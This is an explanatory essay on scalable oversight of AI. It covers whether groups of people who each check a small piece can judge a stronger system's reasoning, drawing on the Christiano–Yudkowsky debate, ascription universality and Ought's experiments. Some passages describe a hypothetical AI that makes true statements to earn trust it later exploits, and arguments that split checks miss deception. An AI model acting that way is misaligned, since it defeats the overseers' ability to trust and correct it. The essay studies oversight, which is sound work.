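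When people divide the checking of an argument and reject it if any step fails, their errors mostly cause them to reject good work. Suppose each checker wrongly rejects a sound step 1% of the time. An argument with 100 sound steps then has a 63% chance of being rejected. If one step is false and its checker misses false steps 1% of the time, the argument has less than a 1% chance of being approved. Rejecting a sound argument is safer than approving a false one, but this protection works only if a checker who sees a single step can spot the flaw.

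### What a split can lose

One of Ought's film-review arguments failed because its subclaims did not establish its main claim, which was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims included that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. These seem to support the main claim, but the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The participants who judged the argument overlooked this gap. The expert arguing against the claim could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no sentence in the review described what was missing.

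In another case, the quotations were misleading out of context. The claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations from a review called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Someone who sees only those words could reasonably accept the claim. The rest of the review makes clear that the activists are immature adults, one of whom has finished college, but this evidence is scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. Giving every helper more context would reduce such errors but make each task longer, and helpers who need the whole document are no longer doing a small part of the work.

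A question can also be divided into the wrong subtasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had an AI model divide questions into subtasks, and people answered those the model was unsure of. This made people more accurate on several kinds of question that split into independent parts, but no better at spotting deception. Xu and colleagues think this is because the subtasks were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. People could have answered every subtask correctly and still missed the deception.

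Some judgments may be impossible to divide. Ought describes a film review that conveys approval through a whole paragraph about the main character's bad luck, although no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. Ten people who each read one sentence could all correctly report that their sentence contains no clear praise.

Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar problem in alignment research. Splitting a question helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research. For example, one part of a safety assessment might be to judge how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and splitting the question further may only produce more questions they disagree about.

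Other tasks depend on what a person has learned over a long time. Someone halfway through a mathematics textbook can solve an exercise because they have spent weeks on the exercises in earlier chapters. A helper with 15 minutes can receive the definitions and theorems from those chapters, but may not have time to learn how to use them.

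## Whether many ordinary minds can follow the reasoning of a superior one

Researchers disagree about whether HCH, the imagined unlimited tree of helpers, could follow reasoning built on ideas that no single helper has time to learn. This disagreement rests on an older one about whether there are ideas that no person can understand.

### Inventing a method that needs calculus

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky describes many copies of a clever helper who knows only arithmetic. Each copy works for one day, long enough to get as far as understanding algebra, and then another takes over. He asks how such a group could ever invent Hessian-free optimization.

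Hessian-free optimization trains a neural network using the rate at which the slope of its error changes, without writing out the full table of those rates. The slope shows which direction reduces the error, and its rate of change shows how far to go. With only one number to adjust, if the slope was 6 and fell by 2 for every unit moved, the lowest point would be three units away. A network with a million adjustable numbers has a million slopes, and each can change with every one of those numbers, so the full table (the Hessian) has a trillion entries. The method avoids storing this table by comparing slopes at nearby points.

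Yudkowsky admits that nobody uses Hessian-free optimization any more. He chose it because it has no obvious everyday comparison. A teacher can explain the rate of change of a slope by talking about acceleration in a car. But Yudkowsky doubts that any metaphor would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Even if such a metaphor existed, he thinks that person would be very unlikely to come up with it.

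He also understood that the real proposal would start with helpers less able than the average person. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel.

### A program that nobody in the group understands

The group could succeed in one way, with each helper following a few simple rules for writing symbols and passing them on, so that together they run a program far more intelligent than any of them. Yudkowsky's challenge rules this out because the program would then be doing the thinking and the helpers would only be its parts.

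Yudkowsky compares this with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and get sensible answers back, but the person in the room understands neither. Searle used the example to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky instead thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. In that case, the person has no control over the room's answers, so if the room ordered dinner, the order would not reflect the person's tastes.

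Similarly, a group made up entirely of well-meaning people can still produce a harmful plan. Suppose a thousand kind people run a program by hand, and one of them adds pairs of numbers all day. The sums would look the same whether the program was designing a medicine or a poison. Letting people break the rules whenever something seemed wrong would not help, because nobody would know when to do it. Yudkowsky concludes that Christiano needs some further assumption to show that the whole group would be safe, and says he does not know what it is.

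Companies are a milder case, because although nobody in a large company understands all of its work, the executives have a rough picture of the whole. One reader of the exchange thought this was why companies usually misbehave only moderately. HCH is more like a company than like Searle's room because the person at the top sees a summary from each branch, though the summaries help only if that person can understand them.

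### How Christiano answers

Christiano agrees that a system can behave badly even if all its parts are well-meaning, and says his argument never assumed otherwise. In his view, a system becomes harmful because something in it searches for plans that score well by the wrong standard. He wants to start with weak helpers that don't do this, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing such a search, and repeat. If a group did run a harmful search, he says, the original problem would return.

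The dispute is then whether people can split up hard thinking without relying on a search they do not understand. Christiano had offered the Go program AlphaGo as a model of how this might work. AlphaGo looks ahead through possible moves, learns to predict what that search will find, and then searches again with the better predictions. Yudkowsky replied that this works because the rules of Go determine who has won. A program that could learn only from its own evaluations of positions would converge on those evaluations and stop improving. People judging a hard question have no such rule to correct them, so helping them think for longer is useful only if longer thought would lead them to the right answer.

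Christiano accepts that his method can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he believes that people, even if each has only a short time, "will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face". He gives no proof, and suggests finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expect different results and running the experiment.

A defender of the proposal added, in the comments, that calculus is a poor example of an idea that many people cannot share. Anything that people can write down formally, they can also divide up, and intuition only gets them to the conclusion faster. Algebra alone is in fact enough to check some of the rules of calculus. To check that the slope of $x^3$ is $3x^2$, a helper can expand the brackets in

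$$\frac{(x+h)^3 - x^3}{h} = 3x^2 + 3xh + h^2$$

and see that only $3x^2$ remains as $h$ shrinks to zero. The next helper can use the result without repeating the work.

This shows how helpers could check calculus once someone has written it down, though inventing it would be much harder. The defender also accepted that this leads back to Yudkowsky's worry that helpers who only manipulate formulas may be unable to tell whether a theory merely makes predictions or is searching for something harmful.

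Another commenter thought the answer depends on how long each helper has. In their view, 100,000 scientists working in turn for a week each could plausibly match one scientist who works for a year, but ten million working for ten minutes each could not match one who works for a week, despite having about 40,000 times as much working time. A scientist with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and then add to it, while ten minutes is too short to catch up.

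In 2018 a supporter thought there was a good chance that people could learn to split up even the design of Hessian-free optimization, and hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, the supporter was happy with the progress of the experiments but called it "much slower than I had hoped". The researchers were then working on physics problems, which the supporter considered easier than Yudkowsky's example.

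### What it would mean to know everything a system knows

Christiano has also tried to define what a group would have to achieve, which he calls ascription universality. Roughly, the group should know everything that the system under review knows, so that the system has no extra knowledge it could use to trick the group.

We can find out what the group believes by asking it. If we ask whether a bridge is safe and the group answers "probably", then it believes the bridge is probably safe.

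This may not work for the system under review, which Christiano treats as a computation, $C$. It might give false answers or not use language at all. An observer then has to ascribe beliefs to $C$ based on its behaviour. If $C$ plays chess, the observer can assume it is trying to win and work out which pieces it must consider valuable. The observer can also examine what the behaviour depends on. If $C$ outputs 1 when given the number 97, and would have output 0 if 97 had not been prime, then $C$ in some sense knows that 97 is prime. Different methods may ascribe different beliefs to the same computation, and the group has to match the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe.

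The next step is to say when the group is better informed than $C$. It would be too strict to require every one of the group's beliefs to be closer to the truth, because $C$ will sometimes make a lucky guess. Christiano therefore compares them from the observer's point of view. The group dominates $C$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1, \mathbb{E}_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1, \mathbb{E}_2)\big]$$

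for every $X$ and every $\Phi$ of the following kinds:

- $X$ is any quantity with a limited range, such as a number that is 1 if a bridge collapses and 0 if it stands.
- $\mathbb{E}_1$ stands for the group's beliefs, so $\mathbb{E}_1[X]$ is its estimate of $X$.
- $\mathbb{E}_2$ stands for the beliefs ascribed to $C$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ without a number stands for the observer's own expectations, and the upright bar means "given".
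- $\Phi(\mathbb{E}_1, \mathbb{E}_2)$ is a piece of information about what the group and $C$ believe. It has to be simple to state and, roughly speaking, may concern only a finite number of their beliefs.

The left side is the observer's estimate of $X$ after learning that information. The right side is what the observer then expects the group's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, finding out what $C$ believes never gives the observer a reason to depart from the group's estimate.

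Suppose $C$ has designed a footbridge. The observer knows that one in ten bridges of this type has cracked steel and will collapse, and the rest will stand. $C$ has a scan of the steel, so it knows whether this one will collapse. The group has not seen the scan and always puts the risk at 10%. If the observer learns nothing about anyone's beliefs, both sides of the formula equal 0.1. Now let $\Phi$ be the information that $C$ is certain the bridge will collapse. The left side rises to 1, because the observer trusts the scan, but the right side stays at 0.1. The group does not dominate $C$, because $C$ knows something the group does not. If the group can elicit the scan result from $C$, its estimate also becomes 1 and the two sides are equal.

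No fixed group could dominate every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore lets the group's resources depend on the computation it reviews, and writes $A[C]$ for the group that reviews $C$. This group might hold a longer debate, use a larger tree of helpers, or be able to inspect how developers trained $C$. A method is ascription universal if $A[C]$ dominates $C$ for every computation $C$. Christiano is mainly interested in cases where $A[C]$ needs only slightly more computing power than $C$.

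### How a group might catch up with a system

Christiano considers a computation that searches for a program with a good record of past predictions, then uses that program on new questions. In the simplest case, the program reasons from general rules, such as that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying at poker. The group can test these rules against the past data, come to believe them, and follow each of the program's deductions.

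The reasoning is harder to follow if the program predicts Bob's behaviour by simulating every atom in the room. The group could accept that the simulation is accurate and still not know what it implies about Bob until someone worked out which atoms he is made of. Christiano hopes that finding this translation from atoms to Bob would not take much more work than finding the program did.

The hardest cases are programs that work well for reasons nobody can explain. Christiano's example is a program that fills in a very large table of numbers and uses one entry to predict whether the stock market will rise. The group could learn from experience to trust that entry. To learn what other information about the world the table contains, the group would have to work out what the other entries mean. Christiano is hopeful about this too but calls the discussion speculative.

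In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu asks whether HCH could match an AI system that reasoned as Srinivasa Ramanujan did. Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician, wrote down thousands of results, mostly without proofs, and most of them turned out to be right. One commenter doubted that his thinking was so different from that of other brilliant mathematicians. But the group may not need to understand the system's reasoning. If the system's statements keep turning out to be true, the group can learn to believe the next one, much as a patient can trust a radiologist with a good record.

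A system might make true statements to earn trust that it will exploit later. Until then, its record would look the same as an honest system's, so the group would have to know why the system makes its statements, not only whether they are true.

Even looking inside the system might miss a danger. Someone could replace a deceptive system with a long list of the answers it would have given. The list would contain no plan to deceive, but relying on it would be just as dangerous. The group would also have to examine the process that produced the list.

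### What the definition leaves open

Christiano presents the definition as preliminary. He says the word "reasonable" is its biggest source of informality, because he has no exact rule for which ways of ascribing beliefs count. The example of the number 97 shows part of the difficulty, since it relies on what $C$ would have done if 97 had not been prime, but 97 is necessarily prime.

The result also depends on the observer. If an engineer knows something about bridges that the group does not, the group fails the test from the engineer's point of view, whatever $C$ knows. If engineers decide that a group dominates an AI system, its users may have different beliefs and reasonably disagree.

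Passing the test would not guarantee safety either, because it would mean only that the observer has no reason to expect $C$ to trick the group. $C$ could still succeed by luck, for instance by relying on an assumption that the group considers silly but that turns out to be true. Christiano thinks this is good enough, because people worry about AI safety when they have some reason to expect harm, and the test would remove one such reason.

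Nobody has shown that any method has the property. Christiano doubts that debate or HCH would have it if helpers could receive any message, because a strange enough message might make a person behave badly. He would restrict what helpers can receive, but this could also cut them off from knowledge they can use only when they see a whole problem. He also thinks the versions of debate and HCH that developers could actually build would need additional mechanisms.

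### Whether any idea is beyond people

The physicist David Deutsch thinks people can follow the reasoning of any other mind. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. In his view, another mind could be faster or hold more in memory, but people can make up for both with time, paper and computers. He considers the belief that humans cannot explain some part of nature no better than a belief in the supernatural.

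Computer science seems to support Deutsch. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, and a person with enough time and paper can do the same by hand. But the person in Searle's Chinese room can also follow the program's every step, and still doesn't understand the Chinese. Deutsch therefore has to make a stronger claim, that people can always find concepts that make sense of what the program is doing.

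It once took the best mathematicians in Europe to develop calculus, and many teenagers now learn it at school, which is some evidence that ordinary minds can follow the reasoning of a superior one. Supporters of this view also point out that chimpanzees will never do mathematics, while nobody has named a useful problem that a superintelligent AI could solve and human civilisation never could. A critic can reply that people could not name such a problem if its concepts were beyond them, just as a chimpanzee cannot wonder about prime numbers. That is possible, but people can state many problems they have no idea how to solve, so they might well be able to state one of these too.

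Language may limit what people can state. Some linguists report that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has no words for exact numbers, so a speaker could not express Fermat's Last Theorem in it. However, speakers could borrow or invent number words, which is the kind of extension Deutsch has in mind.

A more serious difficulty is that some facts may have no explanation short enough to understand. The only good explanation of why one move in Go is better than another may be that it does better across billions of calculated positions. A judge who wanted to know whether the move was good would still be relying on the calculation, even if, as Deutsch could say, people understand everything there is to understand in such a case.

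Arguments that ordinary minds could not follow a superior one, even collectively, often rely on comparisons with other animals. Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them. In one story, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near the ants' colonies, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them there. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

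Conitzer writes about instructing a superior AI system, but two of the stories also apply to checking its work. In one, the humans may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food is but cannot explain a fungal disease, and the ants die. In the other, the humans may act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use a fungicide, and many colonies still collapse. A judge who rejects everything they do not understand could suffer similar losses.

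The stories show what a gap of this size would be like, but they are not evidence that one will exist between people and AI. Conitzer assumes the gap, imagining an AI system that is to people roughly as people are to ants. Ants also cannot read, ask questions or write down what earlier ants discovered, and Deutsch relies on these abilities.

Conitzer's one piece of evidence for a limit is that physicists still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after developing it. This seems weak, because physicists can use the theory to make extremely precise predictions and check them by experiment, so they can verify a great deal without the intuition. But the burden of proof may not be on Conitzer, who only doubts that anyone could be confident that nothing important is beyond human understanding. Deutsch's argument does not seem strong enough to justify that confidence.

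### Understanding in time

A judge has to decide by some deadline, so whether people could understand something in that time matters more than whether they could with unlimited time. Christiano's claim that people would eventually reach good enough answers is about what they could do with unlimited time. Yudkowsky gives each of his helpers one day, which also raises the question of whether they could understand in time.

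The work needed to follow a system could grow much faster than the system. In one version of his argument, Christiano assumes that a group can review reasoning with only a fixed multiple of the work that produced it. If that multiple were ten, a million steps of reasoning would take ten million steps to review. But to understand an unfamiliar method, the group may have to work out how all its parts interact. If the work grew with the square of the number of steps, reviewing the same million steps would take a trillion.

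Adding more people does not always save time. Suppose an AI system produces a new theory every month, and people need a year to learn each one. Twelve teams can keep up if the theories are unrelated, but if each theory builds on the one before, people must learn them in order. After five years the system has produced 60 theories and people have learned five, however many of them are trying. Better teaching could shorten the learning time, and an AI system might be a good teacher, but people would then depend on it to teach them honestly.

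People might therefore be able to understand anything, as Deutsch argues, and still not understand a particular plan soon enough to judge it, as Yudkowsky argues.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn ideas from a stronger mind. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that people did not have. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

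The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the long lists of numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for each position. If $z^+_t$ is the list after $t$ moves of the line that AlphaZero prefers, and $z^-_t$ is the list after $t$ moves of a worse line, they looked for the simplest direction $v$ for which

$$v \cdot z^+_t \ge v \cdot z^-_t \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Such a direction measures something the preferred line has more of throughout. For other concepts, the researchers reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero avoided.

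They then discarded most of the concepts they had found. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero did not know it but could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The concept also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained. People might have been able to learn the discarded concepts too, since many were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

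Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

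Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre of the board. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn near Black's king into moving forward, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left the king exposed, so White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and still come out ahead. Without this detour, which seems to achieve very little, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster also missed a similar plan in another puzzle, and called its key pawn move "not natural".

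Schut and colleagues stress that the study is small and call it a proof of concept. Some of the later puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned from the first set to look for strange moves in general, rather than learning any particular concept. The researchers think this is less likely with players who search for such moves all the time. A comparison group that practised on other AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to settle the question, but the study had none.

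Even so, the result is some evidence against a simple form of the view that a superior mind's ideas must stay out of reach. The players learned something from a few examples, although neither they nor the researchers could fully put the concepts into words. But they were among the best players in the world, and the researchers had selected concepts that another learner could pick up. It is uncertain how much of a strong program's knowledge can be learned in this way. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early stages of processing, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the later stages, which drive its stronger play.

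The puzzles also tested agreement with AlphaZero rather than oversight of it. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who had learned to imitate AlphaZero would do well even where AlphaZero was wrong. To test whether the lessons made the grandmasters better at judging plans, the researchers would have had to include some bad ones and see whether the players rejected them.

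## What happened when groups of people divided hard problems

Christiano suggested settling his disagreement with Yudkowsky by experiment, and Ought later ran some of the first experiments on dividing hard thinking among people. Chess players, mathematicians and website builders have also divided difficult work, for reasons unrelated to AI. These cases differ greatly in how much of the problem each person could see.

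### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers solve programming problems in relay. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem and the earlier players' notes and code, none of which they had seen before, and to add something useful. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that sets puzzles requiring both mathematics and programming and checks the answers automatically. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways, such as 3 + 2 and 3 + 1 + 1. For 100 there are about 190 million, so it helps to count them without listing each one.

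In all, 103 programmers spent a combined 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. This looks like a poor result, because the relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem and the organisers thought that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes. But the time was unevenly spread. Fifteen of the problems had five players or fewer, so they got 50 minutes at most.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem. They had to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, such as 9876543210. Their program recorded which digits each number had used, but a faulty line left out the first digit. The program would have missed 9876543210, because its record would show no 9. The bug was still there when the last player finished. The organisers think it probably contributed to the failure,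 and they think it was hard to find in such a large problem in the ten minutes each player had.

Other chains did better. On one problem, three players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only one hundred-millionth, but the problem still counted as unsolved. One player recalled making the most progress when the notes included a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, a task that requires no knowledge of the larger problem. In a few cases, the same player needed the full ten minutes just to read the problem and what others had tried.

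The organisers concluded that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone on problems like these. However, they had not properly compared the two, and players might have learned to divide the work better with practice. The relay also differed from the tree Christiano imagined, because players worked one after another and could not send out several questions at once.

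### Judging one step without seeing the rest

The relay players could read the whole problem if they had time. In the film-review experiment described earlier, Ought hid the whole problem from participants, who each judged one step of an argument for a claim that was either true or false.

People who saw a claim with no evidence could not tell whether it was true. When they had to guess, they were correct on 20 of the 51 claims. The table shows how the verdicts changed when people judged an argument for the claim.

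| What participants judged | True claims approved | False claims approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Each step of an argument with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time. The method in the last row did better and approved only one false claim, which is encouraging, but it rejected more than half of the true claims. It also took about 32 judgments per argument to check a claim about a review that one person could read in a few minutes.

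These figures make the method look better than it is because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. In the last row, a step passed only if almost every judge gave it at least a 23% chance of being valid, so one sceptical judge could get an argument rejected. Under another rule, a step passed if three-quarters of its judges gave it at least a 50% chance. About a third of the false claims and half of the true ones passed under that rule, and only 59% of the verdicts were correct. The results depended so much on the rule because judges of the same step often disagreed widely.

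Judges could detect some false claims from a single implausible step. In nine of the 25 arguments for false claims, but only one of the 24 for true claims, about a quarter or more of the judges gave some step less than a 25% chance of being valid. Judges were much worse at noticing that something was missing. Ought examined nine false claims that got through under the second rule, and in eight of them the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. This is a serious weakness in using the method to check AI work, because a misleading argument can leave out the fact that would refute it.

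The experiment does not show that longer arguments help. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, and some judges in the last row had access to more text. Ought's staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited short arguments, so the method might do worse on claims from other sources.

### When everyone can see the whole problem

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov beat them after 62 moves and four months, but wrote afterwards that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

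Most of the voters could not have given Kasparov a serious game alone, but they could all see the whole board, and people shared their analysis on a public forum. Four strong young players recommended moves, and voters often followed the advice of one of them, Irina Krush. Many people explored different lines of play, and a few who understood the whole game well combined their findings. Ordinary voters mostly had to recognise good advice, which is closer to judging than to solving.

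In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the Polymath Project by using his blog to invite anyone to help find a new proof of a theorem. The theorem is about noughts and crosses on boards with many dimensions. If there are enough dimensions, nobody can fill a fixed share of the squares without completing a line. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments and found a proof. Contributors could read every comment, work on whatever part they liked and take as long as they wanted. They included some of the world's best mathematicians, so the project wasn't an example of ordinary people combining to match a superior mind.

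A later Polymath project divided its problem more neatly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart, and the participants tried to lower that figure. Zhang's proof worked in stages, each of which passed a few numbers to the next. At the last stage, people looked for a tightly packed list of numbers that passes a simple test. The list 0, 2, 4 fails because one of $n$, $n+2$ and $n+4$ is always divisible by 3, so the three can almost never all be prime. The list 0, 2, 6 passes because no prime always divides one of $n$, $n+2$ and $n+6$. Someone could look for better lists without understanding how the earlier stages worked, and others could check a proposed list by computer. Within months the participants had lowered the limit from 70 million to 4,680.

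This problem split well because the people working on one stage needed only a few numbers from the others. Most complex work can't be divided so cleanly. In 2017 Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine published case studies of six teams, with 22 online workers in total, that each built a website. A workflow set in advance who would do each task and in what order. The workers could see this plan and talk to one another, so they knew far more about the whole project than Ought's judges did. The plans helped them coordinate but often kept them from adapting when the work didn't go as expected. For example, a designer might discover halfway through that the site needs another page, when the programmer's tasks are already set.

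The researchers concluded that fixed workflows may never be able to handle complex work, because such work always requires people to change the plan. Six case studies cannot establish that, and the study did not include teams that worked without a workflow. The findings are a better argument against dividing up all the work in advance than against HCH, in which each helper can choose new subquestions after seeing the first answers.

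### Judging a summary of a book without reading the book

Dividing the work can help people supervise an AI system even when it would be a poor way for them to do the work themselves. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels that were over 100,000 words long on average. The model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so it summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

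Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. At tenfold, a book of 100,000 words would become 10,000 words of summaries, then 1,000, then 100. Someone judging the last step would read about 1,000 words instead of the whole book. People compared pairs of summaries of the same text, and the researchers trained the model on their choices. The researchers estimated that without the division, each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much, because somebody would have had to read the book.

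To test how well this had worked, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training, and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Readers also gave some human summaries these scores. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than human ones. But the larger model did better after training on people's choices than after only learning to imitate human summaries, though it had also received more data. So people who saw only pieces of a book gave feedback that improved summaries of whole books.

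Human feedback on the upper levels of the summary tree added little. A model trained with feedback on only the opening section of each book, up to the first summary of summaries, did about as well as one trained with feedback on the whole tree. Summaries of whole books also scored much lower than the individual steps, partly because people rated each step only against the text the model was given for that step, so a perfect summary of a mistaken summary would get full marks.

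In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model described this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. A judge who had read only that passage might have made the same mistake. Wu and colleagues also point out that a growing love or resentment may show only in small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary, so the summary of the whole book can leave out a main theme.

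The judges in this study were limited by speed, since any of them could have read the book given enough time. Today's models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to divide it to write a summary. People might still want the division for checking, because it lets them trace a surprising claim in a summary down the tree to the passage it came from.

### Letting an AI system choose the pieces

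In the book study, a simple program cut up the text. In the study by Xu and colleagues described earlier, the AI model GPT-5-mini divided the questions where it was least sure of its overall answer. It split each question into about nine parts on average, answered them, and passed people the parts where it was less than 80% confident in its answer, about a fifth of them. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

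Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, by 18 points on very hard academic questions, and by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search. It did not change on three tests of spotting deception, and it fell by about 42 points on GPQA, a set of expert science questions. The samples were very small, with about 30 questions about long passages and 15 from GPQA, so the exact figures are unreliable.

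The largest gain, on the reading questions, probably came mostly from the model's own work. The model passed only 0.5% of the parts to people, one or two in total, though they could also change its other answers. On the web-search questions it passed them almost half of the parts, so the 10-point gain there is better evidence that dividing the work helps people. The paper is inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's answers. If they did, some of the gains could have come from copying.

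Performance on GPQA may have fallen because the participants were not scientists. Someone who cannot do a technical calculation will probably get that part wrong, and the model then has to base its final answer on the mistake. Dividing the work did not help with deception because the parts covered only the topic of each conversation, such as gardening. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question how to divide a check without losing its purpose.

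Combining the model's answers with people's work on parts of the questions gave 69.2% accuracy across all the study's questions, including those the model answered alone. The model by itself scored 68.9%. The study was far too small to tell whether this difference was real.

### What companies show about splitting up thinking

Wentworth thinks such experiments mostly confirm what anyone who has worked in a company already knows. In a deliberately one-sided 2022 post, Wentworth describes HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and asks why anyone would expect good answers from one. Most bureaucrats want to help, but large organisations still divide thinking badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to define the boundaries between their tasks.

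Another reader said from experience that ten engineers can design a better device than one, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem is to change the software, which someone who knows only about the laser will not think of. The reader expected the project to collapse if the ten were replaced with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

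Wentworth's other main example is a business owner who needs a contract and works with a lawyer, when neither knows the other's field. Wentworth expects them to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. This resembles sandwiching, with the lawyer in place of the AI system, and people have had centuries and plenty of money to solve the problem. Wentworth reports seeing the same thing in software companies, where a product designer who can program does much better than a designer working with a programmer.

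This seems right, although nobody in the discussion had data on contracts. But an owner with a lawyer usually gets a far better contract than an owner without one. The example suggests that dividing knowledge between two people makes the result worse than if one person had it all, but it doesn't show whether the result is good enough. That depends on the stakes, since a slightly worse contract is tolerable but a missed flaw in a safety assessment may not be.

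Some readers objected that companies achieve things that individuals cannot. One pointed out that start-ups with more employees tend to be worth more. Wentworth replied that success may lead companies to hire people rather than the reverse, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Wentworth also accepts that people can divide some work very well, as on an assembly line. But a plan to solve alignment by dividing the work could fail if even one necessary part cannot be split without losing something crucial.

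Bowkis and colleagues set a lower standard, asking only that each part be easier to judge than the whole. The two positions are compatible because a method can make judges better and still leave them too unreliable to trust with a dangerous system.

### Whether ideal helpers would do better

Wei Dai replied that companies differ from HCH in two ways. First, employees have different interests, while the helpers in HCH would all want the same thing. Dai noted that economists explain most of the inefficiency of organisations by assuming that people's interests differ, and that their models would make little sense otherwise. Second, employees are expensive, so companies hire fewer people to coordinate the others, while HCH could have any number of coordinators.

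Wentworth answered that shared goals don't remove the problem. Wentworth had worked for start-ups of about 20 people each, which had few selfish employees but plenty of trouble coordinating. A participant in the discussion described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. Most of the negotiation stopped after they agreed that anyone could take any risk if they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus.

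The example supports both sides. Honest people with a common aim still needed a lot of effort to learn how much each activity mattered to the others. But they solved most of the problem with one good rule, and HCH could use good rules too. Dai also pointed out that laborious negotiation is less of an obstacle when labour is free, and said that Wentworth had still not explained why free labour and shared goals would not be enough.

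Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed with Dai and added that AI helpers could learn elaborate ways of working together. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, but developers have to teach them only once if all the helpers are copies of one model. Shah thought the relay players could probably have done much better if they had agreed on a method beforehand.

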